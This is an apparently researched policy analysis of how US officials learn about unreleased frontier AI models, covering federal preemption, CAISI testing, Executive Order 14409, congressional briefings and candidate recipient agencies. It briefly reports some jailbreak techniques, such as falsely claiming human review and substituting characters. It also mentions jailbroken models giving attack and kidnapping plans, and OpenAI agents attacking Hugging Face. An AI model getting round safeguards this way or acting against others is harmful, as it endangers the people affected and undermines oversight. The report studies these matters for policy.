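| Incident reports within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | Within 72 hours, with a wider definition of an incident |
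| Registration in New York | Federal registration and a public list of developers |
| Yearly audit in Illinois | Yearly audit by a third party |
| New York officials' power to consider further reporting duties | None for the states |

The most important loss is in the last row. New York's new office might one day require developers to report each new internal model, a requirement that none of the federal proposals includes. The override would prevent the office from doing so, and unlike the freeze in the June draft, it has no end date.

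The wording could also lead to a lawsuit over existing state laws. The bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure, audits or incidents. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because the law took effect in January 2026. Developers could cite the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, which names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

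A more immediate problem is timing. The FRONTIER Act's override of state laws would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but Commerce would have 180 days to set up a reporting channel. Khan warned in June that, under OpenAI's similar plan, Congress might cancel state laws before the federal system could work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and covered existing state laws, California could lose its March and June summaries, while Commerce might not be ready until 28 August. A developer that lost control of a model in April might have no US authority to notify, unless someone's life was in danger and it had to call the police.

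Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would override some of California's rules, so the company evidently considers its bill strong enough. Bullock's comparison gives states a reason to doubt that. Congress could protect states from the worst outcome by keeping their reporting duties in force until Commerce has received its first federal reports.

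## How does voluntary government access to unreleased models work?

Until Congress passes a law, US officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Five developers have agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, access to unreleased models. The White House has built a separate framework under Executive Order 14409, with the NSA in the main role.

### CAISI's testing agreements

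CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Their main term gave officials access to major new models "prior to and following their public release", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

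On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Neither Meta nor Safe Superintelligence is among the five participants, so SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) goes too far when it concludes that every major US developer now takes part.

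CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A safeguarded model may refuse to write an attack even if it is able to. Officials need to know whether it is able to, because a thief or a skilled user might get past the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests. Some tests take place in classified settings, where the specialists can presumably use secret knowledge that companies lack.

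By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, and some were of models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say how many took place before release or which companies' models they covered.

SecureWorld reports that testers working with Anthropic found they could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. The example shows that outside testing can improve a product's safeguards, but it is little evidence of whether CAISI has ever warned officials of a new capability.

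CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to an AP story carried by Broadband Breakfast. The office still publishes some work on methods. In late November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives someone with a task, and "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term Trump has ordered agencies to use instead of AI. The guide may help outsiders judge how officials should test models, but it can't replace the results.

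### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up a testing process and a framework for access. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. The NSA director sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that this puts an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian standards body, in charge of judging commercial products. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify. The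 order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which could reduce the uncertainty.

A developer can then ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. This is the earliest contact the order provides for, and it could happen months before release. But the developer decides whether and when to ask, and the NSA can hardly run its benchmark on an internal model it can't access.

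A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often describe this as access before public release. The difference is large when a developer releases a model in stages. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. If "several weeks" means three, they got access on about 17 March, so a full 30-day window would have opened on 15 February, nine days before most Anthropic staff could use the model. A window tied to public release would never have opened, because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

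The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that gives the government two days still meets the order's terms. The framework must include protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. But the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on another law.

The government and the developer can also choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, which other parts of the order also support. CISA must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. These measures are sensible responses to the problems with Mythos Preview, which CISA itself was still waiting for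 two weeks after the announcement. But they come without new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance for new models, so the order does not create a licensing scheme. The section does not limit agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

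### The framework since August

Officials negotiated the details with the companies. The Financial Times reported in early July that the two sides were discussing standards for releasing advanced models, according to Stan (2026), *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*. On 3 August a White House official told CBS News that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day.

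The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It also kept the testing metrics secret (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again. There is no public list of participants, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has joined.

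Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold, and for attackers to learn which abilities worry officials most. The White House could, without weakening the test, publish the names of participants, how long officials have to respond, and whether the framework covers models that a company never plans to release.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes another voluntary agreement, which Trump and six companies signed at the end of September. Unlike the framework, which covers government access, this agreement deals with companies' internal controls.

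| Arrangement | Known participants | What the developer offers | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Access for testers before and after release | The companies' names and the number of evaluations up to May 2026 |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 | None named | Up to 30 days' access before trusted partners | The order, but not the framework |
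| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The two-page text |

Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, so the government would learn about a new model this way only if the company chose to share the information.

The latest public sign of activity on the framework is a mid-November meeting of officials from the president's AI task force at the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the national cyber director and the White House science adviser discussed testing models before release under the June order. Participation was still voluntary, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. The officials also recommended that agencies limit companies'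 liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers of unspecified consequences if they did not report incidents. The report does not mention similar liability protection for a company whose model shows alarming capabilities in a government test.

### Models that a company never plans to release

The order has a gap that the America First Policy Institute calls the "undisclosed-models loophole". The order counts the 30 days of access back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if the developer has no such plan, as with Anthropic's Model 2. The developer could still ask whether the model is covered, since it is "under development", but the order does not say what happens if it is. The institute considers it unclear whether "under development" gives officials any access. The August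 framework may have settled the question, but people who have not read it cannot tell.

The June export controls had a similar gap. According to the institute, a reportedly leaked copy of the Commerce Department's letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so a foreign employee who lost access to those models might still have been able to use a stronger successor inside the company.

The institute's best argument for closing the gap is the risk of theft. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model that the US government had never used, that service would have better hacking tools than the people defending American networks. The institute also worries about misuse by staff, and says that perhaps as many as half of the researchers at top AI companies are unvetted Chinese nationals. That figure comes from its own research, and nationality is a poor predictor of whether a person would misuse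 a model. Any employee with unrestricted access could do so, which gives companies a reason to limit and log internal use whatever the government does.

The simplest of the institute's three remedies is for the agencies to interpret "under development" broadly. A developer in the framework would give the government access to a model, even an unfinished one, as soon as it matched or beat the company's best existing model on the classified benchmark. This needs no new order or law, and it would stop a company from avoiding the framework by saying it did not intend to release a particular version.

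The rule could also create a lot of work. No one can be sure that a model has set a new record until someone runs the classified tests on it, and companies produce many versions. If five developers each had a new best version every two weeks, officials would have to test 130 models a year, more than five times CAISI's average pace so far. The NSA may have far more capacity than CAISI, and developers could use unclassified tests to decide which versions to send. Limiting the rule to models near the "covered" threshold would cut the number further. Companies could still decline to take part.

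Under the institute's strictest option, the president would require top companies to give agencies access to new models that are covered or likely to be. This would reach companies that refuse to volunteer. The institute does not name the legal power he would use, and Section 3(c) rules out this order. President Biden's reporting rule, which rested on the Defense Production Act, ended after the change of president, and a requirement passed by Congress would be harder to reverse. A requirement of either kind would also concentrate sensitive details of the companies' newest models in government systems. The Congressional Research Service warns that such a concentration could attract attackers even under the voluntary order.

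The remaining option is regular reporting, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices. Companies would report the benchmark scores of their best unreleased models, how much computing power they use to run them, and any weaknesses in the models and their infrastructure. The president could make this voluntary or compulsory. The reports would give officials much more detail than the quarterly risk summaries that California and New York require, and officials would learn of new models sooner. If reports had been due at the end of each month, officials would have learned of Mythos Preview on 28 February, 38 days before Anthropic announced it, and of Model 2 by 31 July, two weeks before the public did.

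Reporting also has drawbacks. Defenders cannot use a report to find flaws in their software, and officials would have to trust the company's own scores. A list of weaknesses in a company's infrastructure would be valuable to spies, so it might be better to leave that out of the report. Even so, reporting looks like the best place to start, because officials need to know that a model exists before they can ask to test it, and a short report takes little time to write or read. The institute suggests building similar benchmarks for dangers other than hacking, such as biological weapons, once the capabilities become advanced enough, but officials would need the benchmarks before then to get any warning.

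### How voluntary was the GPT-5.6 release?

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major test of the administration's approach, though the framework was not yet ready. In the last week of June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

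Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff about the plan on 24 June and discussed the model with Lutnick the same day. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. OpenAI launched the limited preview two days later. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that 20 partners would get access.

Accounts of the government's role differ. The Information reported that Altman told staff in a memo that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' names with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report the company's explanation that it sends names and the government gives feedback. A company can ignore feedback, but not an approval requirement. The memo is probably closer to what happened, because Altman had less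 reason to soften the point for his own staff. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* also cites a source who said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI cooperated willingly. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models on 12 June, so the government's involvement began at least two weeks before launch. Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible, and he hoped for one within a couple of weeks. No agency issued an order, and the company could legally have refused.

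The release was legally voluntary, but OpenAI was under considerable pressure to agree because refusing would have been risky. Lutnick had just used export controls against OpenAI's main rival, and his department only began to relax them on 26 June, the day GPT-5.6 launched. Altman could not know whether the same would happen to OpenAI, but he knew it was possible and how much it would hurt the company. OpenAI also asked that this kind of process not become the "long-term default", which suggests that it agreed without much enthusiasm.

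The government also had no published standard for its request. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, was below the "Critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's own safety policy. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The NSA's threshold was not due until August. The next developer can infer very little from the term "Mythos-like" about whether its model will be treated the same way.

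Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the government's recent use of its existing powers "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, similarly criticises informal licensing without consistent rules. Their objection is partly about fairness, because officials who decide case by case can favour one company over another, and the losing company has nowhere to appeal. A formal licensing law would at least have to set out criteria that a court could check. The administration's defenders could reasonably say that in June it needed to act on GPT-5.6 before any such law or framework existed, but that defence is weaker now that the framework is complete and still secret.

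### What a developer gains and loses

A developer that takes part gets free testing by people with access to classified information, and the chance to fix weaknesses before attackers find them. SecureWorld adds that participating companies help define what counts as safe AI, which can increase demand for the security products they sell. Ropes & Gray warns that companies that stay out may face informal pressure, and that voluntary schemes with many members tend to become the standard by which others judge whether a company has been careful enough.

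The most obvious drawback of taking part is delay, but a developer can avoid most of it by involving the government early, so that officials test the model during the several weeks staff already need to prepare it for release. If a company waits until the model is ready and then gives the government a full 30 days, it loses a month. Time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, and at that pace the time horizon of a rival's best model would grow by about 19% during the wait. Competitors that have not joined can release immediately, so a voluntary scheme puts careful companies at a disadvantage unless officials pressure the others, which makes the scheme less voluntary.

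The Congressional Research Service also expects participating developers to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models and what their own safety tests found. Choosing trusted partners carries commercial risks, because companies with early access to the strongest models gain an advantage over their competitors.

Cooperation doesn't guarantee good treatment. Anthropic's testing agreement did not protect it from the export controls, while OpenAI, which also cooperated, was able to launch on schedule to a small group. The cases differ in important ways, since officials acted against Anthropic after learning of a way around its safeguards. But a developer would still struggle to tell from them what it gets for taking part. The government could make this clearer by promising to answer within a fixed time, giving written reasons for any request to delay, and letting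 companies appeal.

The framework is least likely to attract foreign developers. Ropes & Gray notes that submitting a model to an American intelligence agency could cause legal and security problems in a company's home country. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers seem very unlikely to do so, and US officials will usually have to wait until their models are released to test them.

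## What do private briefings of officials achieve?

Government testers may get to run an unreleased model, but most senior officials and members of Congress learn about one in a meeting with its developer. No law requires these briefings or specifies what they cover or who attends.

### The record since 2023

Closed sessions on AI predate the current models. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums", where technology executives met senators without press or public. In January 2024 about 100 lawmakers, staff and others tried out chatbots with hackers at a private event in a House office building, according to Axios' *Hackers bring AI security tests to Capitol Hill* (2024). The models used there, such as Meta's Llama 2, were already public. The House Homeland Security Committee also discussed AI in December 2025, but in a public hearing.

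In 2026 the briefings turned to models that the public could not use. *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) describes a closed meeting on 18 March between Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and members of the Homeland Security Committee. On 23 April OpenAI briefed the committee's staff on a hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and Anthropic briefed them separately on Mythos Preview. OpenAI also briefed other House and Senate committees and the White House that week, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Anthropic returned on 13 May to demonstrate Mythos live.

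On 21 July, OpenAI's head of public affairs, Chris Lehane, said that Sam Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers the following week on a new family of models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* reports that he met Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno on 29 July.

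The speakers in September were outside experts rather than developers. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) names the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders invited both parties, but only one Republican came, according to *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (SBS, 2026), a Korean report based on NBC and AFP.

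| Date in 2026 | Who briefed whom | Who arranged it | Setting | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Anthropic, committee members | Not stated | Closed | Broad topics | Thomas |
| 23 April | OpenAI and Anthropic, committee staff | Not stated | Classified | The subjects, and short comments from both companies | Axios |
| 13 May | Anthropic, committee members | Not stated | Closed | Anonymous accounts from two people | CyberScoop |
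| 29 July | Altman, senators | OpenAI | Closed | Some of the senators' names, and Altman's remarks to reporters | CNA |
| 16 September | Outside experts, members of both chambers | Senator Bernie Sanders | Closed | Remarks to reporters afterwards | SBS |

Nobody has said publicly whether the committee or the company asked for the first three sessions. A committee aide called the April sessions "proactive engagement", which could describe a request from either side. This matters because whoever asks for a meeting usually sets its agenda.

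### What a meeting can do that a form cannot

Private briefings can happen quickly. Within days after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing and Senator Mark Warner had spoken with OpenAI employees, according to Henrys in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. By comparison, California's incident-reporting rule allows 15 days.

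Officials can also ask questions that written disclosures, such as California's quarterly summaries, do not cover. On 13 May committee members asked whether CISA had the model, whether Anthropic's legal fight with the Pentagon was getting in the way, and what such tools would mean for state governments and water systems, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

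Written material can be stolen or carelessly exposed, as when Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos leaked in March, and some findings are too dangerous to risk that. This winter, a private disclosure led to public action. On 2 December the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The NSA did not name a company, an algorithm or a finding, according to Freedom Bunker's *Adversaries Are Already Collecting* (2026), which mixes polemic with useful quotations from the agency. This let network owners act without revealing to attackers which algorithms to target.

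Outsiders cannot judge how serious the discoveries were. On the same day, the NSA joined two other offices in saying that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, which is hard to reconcile with the urgency of its own advice. It is also unclear which company prompted the advice. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on the mathematics behind the new encryption standards, using findings from an internal research model. *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed* (Shao, 2026) reports the two events together, while Freedom Bunker thinks they are unrelated. No one has said whether the companies informed the government in a meeting or in writing.

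### What a demonstration does to its audience

Demonstrating a model is the most powerful thing a briefing can do, and the easiest to misread. In the same week as the classified sessions in April, members of the Homeland Security Committee tried jailbroken models, whose safeguards have been bypassed or removed, at a closed event the committee held with a counterterrorism centre. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială poate fi manipulată pentru a planifica atacuri teroriste*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, describes a test in which researchers asked an ordinary model and a jailbroken one to plan an attack on a celebration of the United States' 250th anniversary. The ordinary model refused, and the jailbroken one produced step-by-step instructions. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, asked how someone might kidnap a member of Congress and got methods, places and times in under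 three seconds.

Axios reports that the session gave members of Congress new urgency about regulating AI. Republican Rep. August Pfluger called what he had seen "very scary", and Rep. Andy Ogles, also a Republican, said Congress was "light years behind". A written report would probably not have created that urgency in one afternoon.

But members could not tell from the display how much danger the models added. A fast answer impresses an audience, though a model can write a useless plan as quickly as a good one. Neither account mentions anyone checking whether the plans would work, or whether a person with a search engine could have done as well. Ogles also pointed out that most of what he saw was "readily off the shelf". The event was therefore about freely available models, and members learned nothing from it about what companies were holding back, even though some members were dealing with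 both subjects that week.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined a similar danger in a written report. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring of 2026 and got past the safeguards of each in under 12 hours. They then assembled attack plans and, after consulting experts, judged them largely viable. GAO withheld its methods of getting past the safeguards. It took written responses from the companies and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to compare the platforms. The findings suggest that the members were right to be worried, but they did not reach the public until 18 November, about half a year after the tests.

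The Mythos demonstration was similarly hard to interpret. A committee aide told reporters that members saw the model find and reason through software flaws, but Rep. Lou Correa told Politico that it had easily broken into his bank account (*What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington*). Correa may have seen a simulation, since breaking into a real account would have needed the bank's cooperation. Outsiders cannot verify this, and they also cannot check Warner's account of the test on classified systems.

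### What the developer controls

In most briefings, the company decides what to include and has no duty to disclose everything. When Clark met the committee on 18 March, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 22 days. A leak revealed the model eight days after the meeting. Thomas reports that the discussion covered national security, cybersecurity and the governance of AI, and does not mention the model. Clark may have raised it. If he did not, he broke no rule, and the members would have had no way of knowing to ask about it.

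The company usually decides the timing too, and a meeting directly informs only the people who attend. Several of the lawmakers with most reason to be there missed the demonstration on 13 May, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. One of the three was due to get a summary from staff, but all of them could have read a written briefing later.

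Altman's visit in July shows how easily a company can combine disclosure with lobbying. OpenAI presented the visit as a preview of new models, but Lehane used the announcement to argue for a national standard and said that OpenAI would otherwise press the states to adopt matching laws. OpenAI was also learning about its future rules that week. Altman had already seen the administration's proposed testing framework, which was still unpublished, according to a CNBC report cited in The Free Press Journal's *I Mean There Could Be, Yeah*.

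The Hugging Face attack, which many in Washington most wanted to discuss, came up only "a little bit" with the senators that Wednesday, by Altman's account. When a reporter asked him whether OpenAI's systems might have hacked others, he said "there could be, yeah" and moved on. Warner's office did not publish an agenda for his own meeting with Altman, according to *Sam Altman și Jensen Huang merg în Congresul SUA* (Moise, 2026), so the two may have discussed the attack in more depth.

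Some briefings come close to sales meetings. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI was briefing members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted and signed up for GPT-5.4-Cyber. This isn't necessarily bad, since defenders need the tools. After the May demonstration, the committee aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed access to the best models. That was probably correct, but it was also what Anthropic wanted during its dispute with the Pentagon. Officials who hear the case only from the seller will find it hard to tell what the government needs from what the seller wants.

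Separate meetings also make companies hard to compare. In June, ten days after export controls led Anthropic to switch off its strongest models, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) described it as rivalling Mythos but drawing far less political resistance. The weakness officials had learned about in the safeguards on Anthropic's models may have justified the difference. But without the same tests and questions for both companies, nobody could show that the difference in treatment followed from a difference in danger. In September, ten House members from both parties wrote that they could not rely on companies' "self-selected public reporting" of incidents, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The objection applies at least as well to private briefings, where the company also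 selects the listeners.

### Briefings and filings compared

A filing here means a written report that a state law requires.

| | Private briefing | Filing under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Same day, if both sides are willing | 72 hours or 15 days after an incident, otherwise every three months |
| Content | The developer chooses, and officials can ask for more | The law sets the subject, but the developer need not list its models |
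| Questions | On the spot | Only if the agency follows up |
| Live demonstration | Possible | Not possible |
| Who learns | Those who get an invitation and attend | A named office, which may lack staff to read it |
| Record | Often none | A document that the office can keep |
| Comparing companies | Very difficult | Easier, though companies use different tests |
| False or missing information | No AI law covers it | The state can penalise some false statements |
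| Lobbying | Often in the same meeting | Little opportunity |

A filing is better than a briefing for establishing that a model exists and when staff began to use it, because the company can later be held to a written date, though a briefing is better for explaining what that date means. It would therefore make sense for the filing to come first, so that officials already know which model to ask about when they are briefed.

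### What would make a briefing reliable

The easiest way to improve private briefings is to hold them on a fixed schedule. A committee that met each leading developer once a month would have met Anthropic at least once in the 42 days before it announced Mythos Preview, whatever the company preferred. Regular meetings would also be less newsworthy, and a company could no longer use the timing of a visit to send a message. The committee could hold an extra session after any serious incident.

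The company should also leave a short written summary signed by a named employee. It could list the strongest internal models, the dates when staff got broad access, the main test results and what the company does not yet know. If the summary is sensitive, the committee can keep it in a secure room. The members who missed the May demonstration could have read such a summary the next day, and the committee could have checked Correa's account against it.

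Officials could compare briefings more easily if every developer answered the same questions: what its most capable model is, what that model can do that its public models can't, who outside the company has tested it, and what has gone wrong since the last briefing. The answers would not line up perfectly, because companies would still choose many of their own tests, but officials would notice if one company refused to answer a question that four competitors had answered.

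A briefing is of little use unless someone in the room can tell a good answer from an evasive one, so a technical adviser should attend, ideally one who has tested the model. Warner and Tom Cotton, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, which was using it. Rudd had no product to sell, although his agency has its own interest in having such tools. GAO's investigators, who have now tested four companies' products, would be another choice. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that on 30 November Thompson and another House Democrat, James Walkinshaw, asked Garbarino for a classified session on AI and encryption with Anthropic, OpenAI, CISA, NIST and the office of the director of national intelligence. With companies and agencies in one room, members could check each account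 against the others.

All four changes depend on companies agreeing to them. Congress can add pressure because its committees can issue subpoenas, legal orders to testify or hand over documents. Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many subpoenas once Democrats take over both chambers in January (quoted in Lau et al.).

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) go further, arguing in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the sessions should be public. They point out that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of the 2023 forums, and argue that the secrecy contributed to the failure of the bills that followed. That contribution is hard to prove, and Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Their complaint about the missing record is stronger, and it also applies to more recent meetings. The September session was a briefing rather than a formal hearing, so there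 were no minutes or sworn testimony (HuffPost Greece, 2026). The public heard mainly what participants chose to repeat, such as Hinton's warning that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

A public hearing would be a good place to discuss most of what private briefings cover, except for details such as how a model breaks encryption. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) covered a House Oversight roundtable in April where lawmakers raised their fears about Mythos with AI executives and other experts, and readers could see who had asked what. A committee could hold the classified part in private and, within a few weeks, publish who attended, which models they discussed and what the company promised to do.

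## Which parts of government should receive the reports?

A US developer with an alarming unreleased model can already tell at least nine public bodies about it, from the NSA to California's Office of Emergency Services. No federal law specifies which of them to tell first, so developers have mostly chosen for themselves. The choice matters because a report is wasted on an office that cannot understand or act on it, and an office that wants the capability for itself may misuse what it learns.

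### Six tests for a recipient

O'Brien and colleagues want an office that receives such reports to have technical expertise, trusted relationships with developers and defenders, impartiality and very strong security. Those qualities suit an office that only passes warnings on. A fuller set of tests would ask whether the recipient has:

- staff who can tell a serious test result from a weak one
- security clearances and systems that can hold secrets
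- the power to act, or a direct line to a body that has it
- independence from the companies
- no use of its own for the capability
- a legislature that can find out what it did with a warning

Developers can be less candid with an agency that has the power to act against them. O'Brien and colleagues saw an advantage in CAISI's predecessor being part of NIST, which is not a regulator, because companies might worry less about reporting to it. They also considered the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, because it already received reports under President Biden's 2023 order. The department has since used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's strongest models, so a developer would now think hard before volunteering an alarming result to the bureau.

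| Recipient | Skill and security | Power to act | Possible conflict | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models, some in classified settings, on $10 million a year | None over developers | Needs developers' consent for access | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| NSA | Strong on both | Decides which models are "covered" | Uses frontier models itself | Congress, mostly in secret |
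| CISA | Has lost more than a third of its staff | Can issue binding directives to civilian agencies | Few | Congress |
| Treasury | Knows banks better than AI | Leads the clearinghouse for software flaws | May put the financial sector first | Congress |
| National Cyber Director | Coordinates rather than tests | Works through other agencies | Part of the White House | The president first, then Congress |
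| Congressional committees | Few technical staff, but some can hold secrets | Subpoenas and legislation | Developers lobby members | Voters |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Disaster agency, not a model tester | The state Attorney General can sue | Few | State legislature |
| EU AI Office | Gets the fullest reports, mostly at release | The Commission can fine developers | Few | European Parliament |
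| UK AISI | Tests models before release, with much more money than CAISI | None over developers | Needs developers' consent for access | UK Parliament |

No body in the table meets every criterion. CAISI and UK AISI understand models well but cannot make a developer do anything. California's office receives reports by law and would be useful if an attack shut down hospitals, but it would need outside help to judge a test result.

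### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA is the strongest candidate on skill and secrecy. It collects foreign intelligence and helps protect national security systems, so its staff can compare a hacking model with methods that companies never see. In December it also used secret reports to protect the public when it told network operators to speed up their move to new encryption without revealing the discoveries behind the advice.

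But an agency that hacks foreign computers to spy benefits from a software flaw only while the flaw is unpatched. Suppose a developer reports 100 flaws that its new model has found, and the NSA keeps five of them secret for espionage. The NSA's foreign targets would stay exposed, and so would every American hospital that runs the same software. CISA does not spy, so it would have no reason to keep any of the flaws secret.

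The NSA's power to judge models creates another conflict of interest. Under Executive Order 14409, its director decides which models are "covered", and developers can give the government covered models before partners get them. A lower threshold therefore gives the agency more models to try. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview in April despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. An agency that relies on one company's model might also be slow to raise problems with it.

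Under the order's text in the Federal Register, access must be subject to "use" requirements as well as confidentiality rules, so the framework could limit the agency to testing a model during those 30 days. Outsiders cannot check whether it does, because the framework is unpublished.

The best fix would be to have the NSA run the classified tests and a civilian official with no intelligence role set the threshold. If the NSA wanted to keep a reported flaw secret, it would have to tell the congressional intelligence committees.

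### The 2024 clearinghouse proposal

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, proposes that one office receive reports and many agencies respond to them. Finders, who may be developers, outside evaluators, independent researchers or government testers, discover that a model has a dangerous ability. A coordinator receives their evidence, checks the type and severity of the danger, and passes important reports on to defenders, which are the agencies, companies and others that can reduce the harm.

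Each kind of danger would have a standing group of defenders with a lead agency. The tentative leads are CISA for hacking, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear weapons. No agency is an obvious fit for models that act on their own and escape control, so the coordinator would lead on those. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

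The paper estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report. The cost is modest for a federal programme, but it equals 80% of CAISI's current budget, so CAISI could not take on the work without new money.

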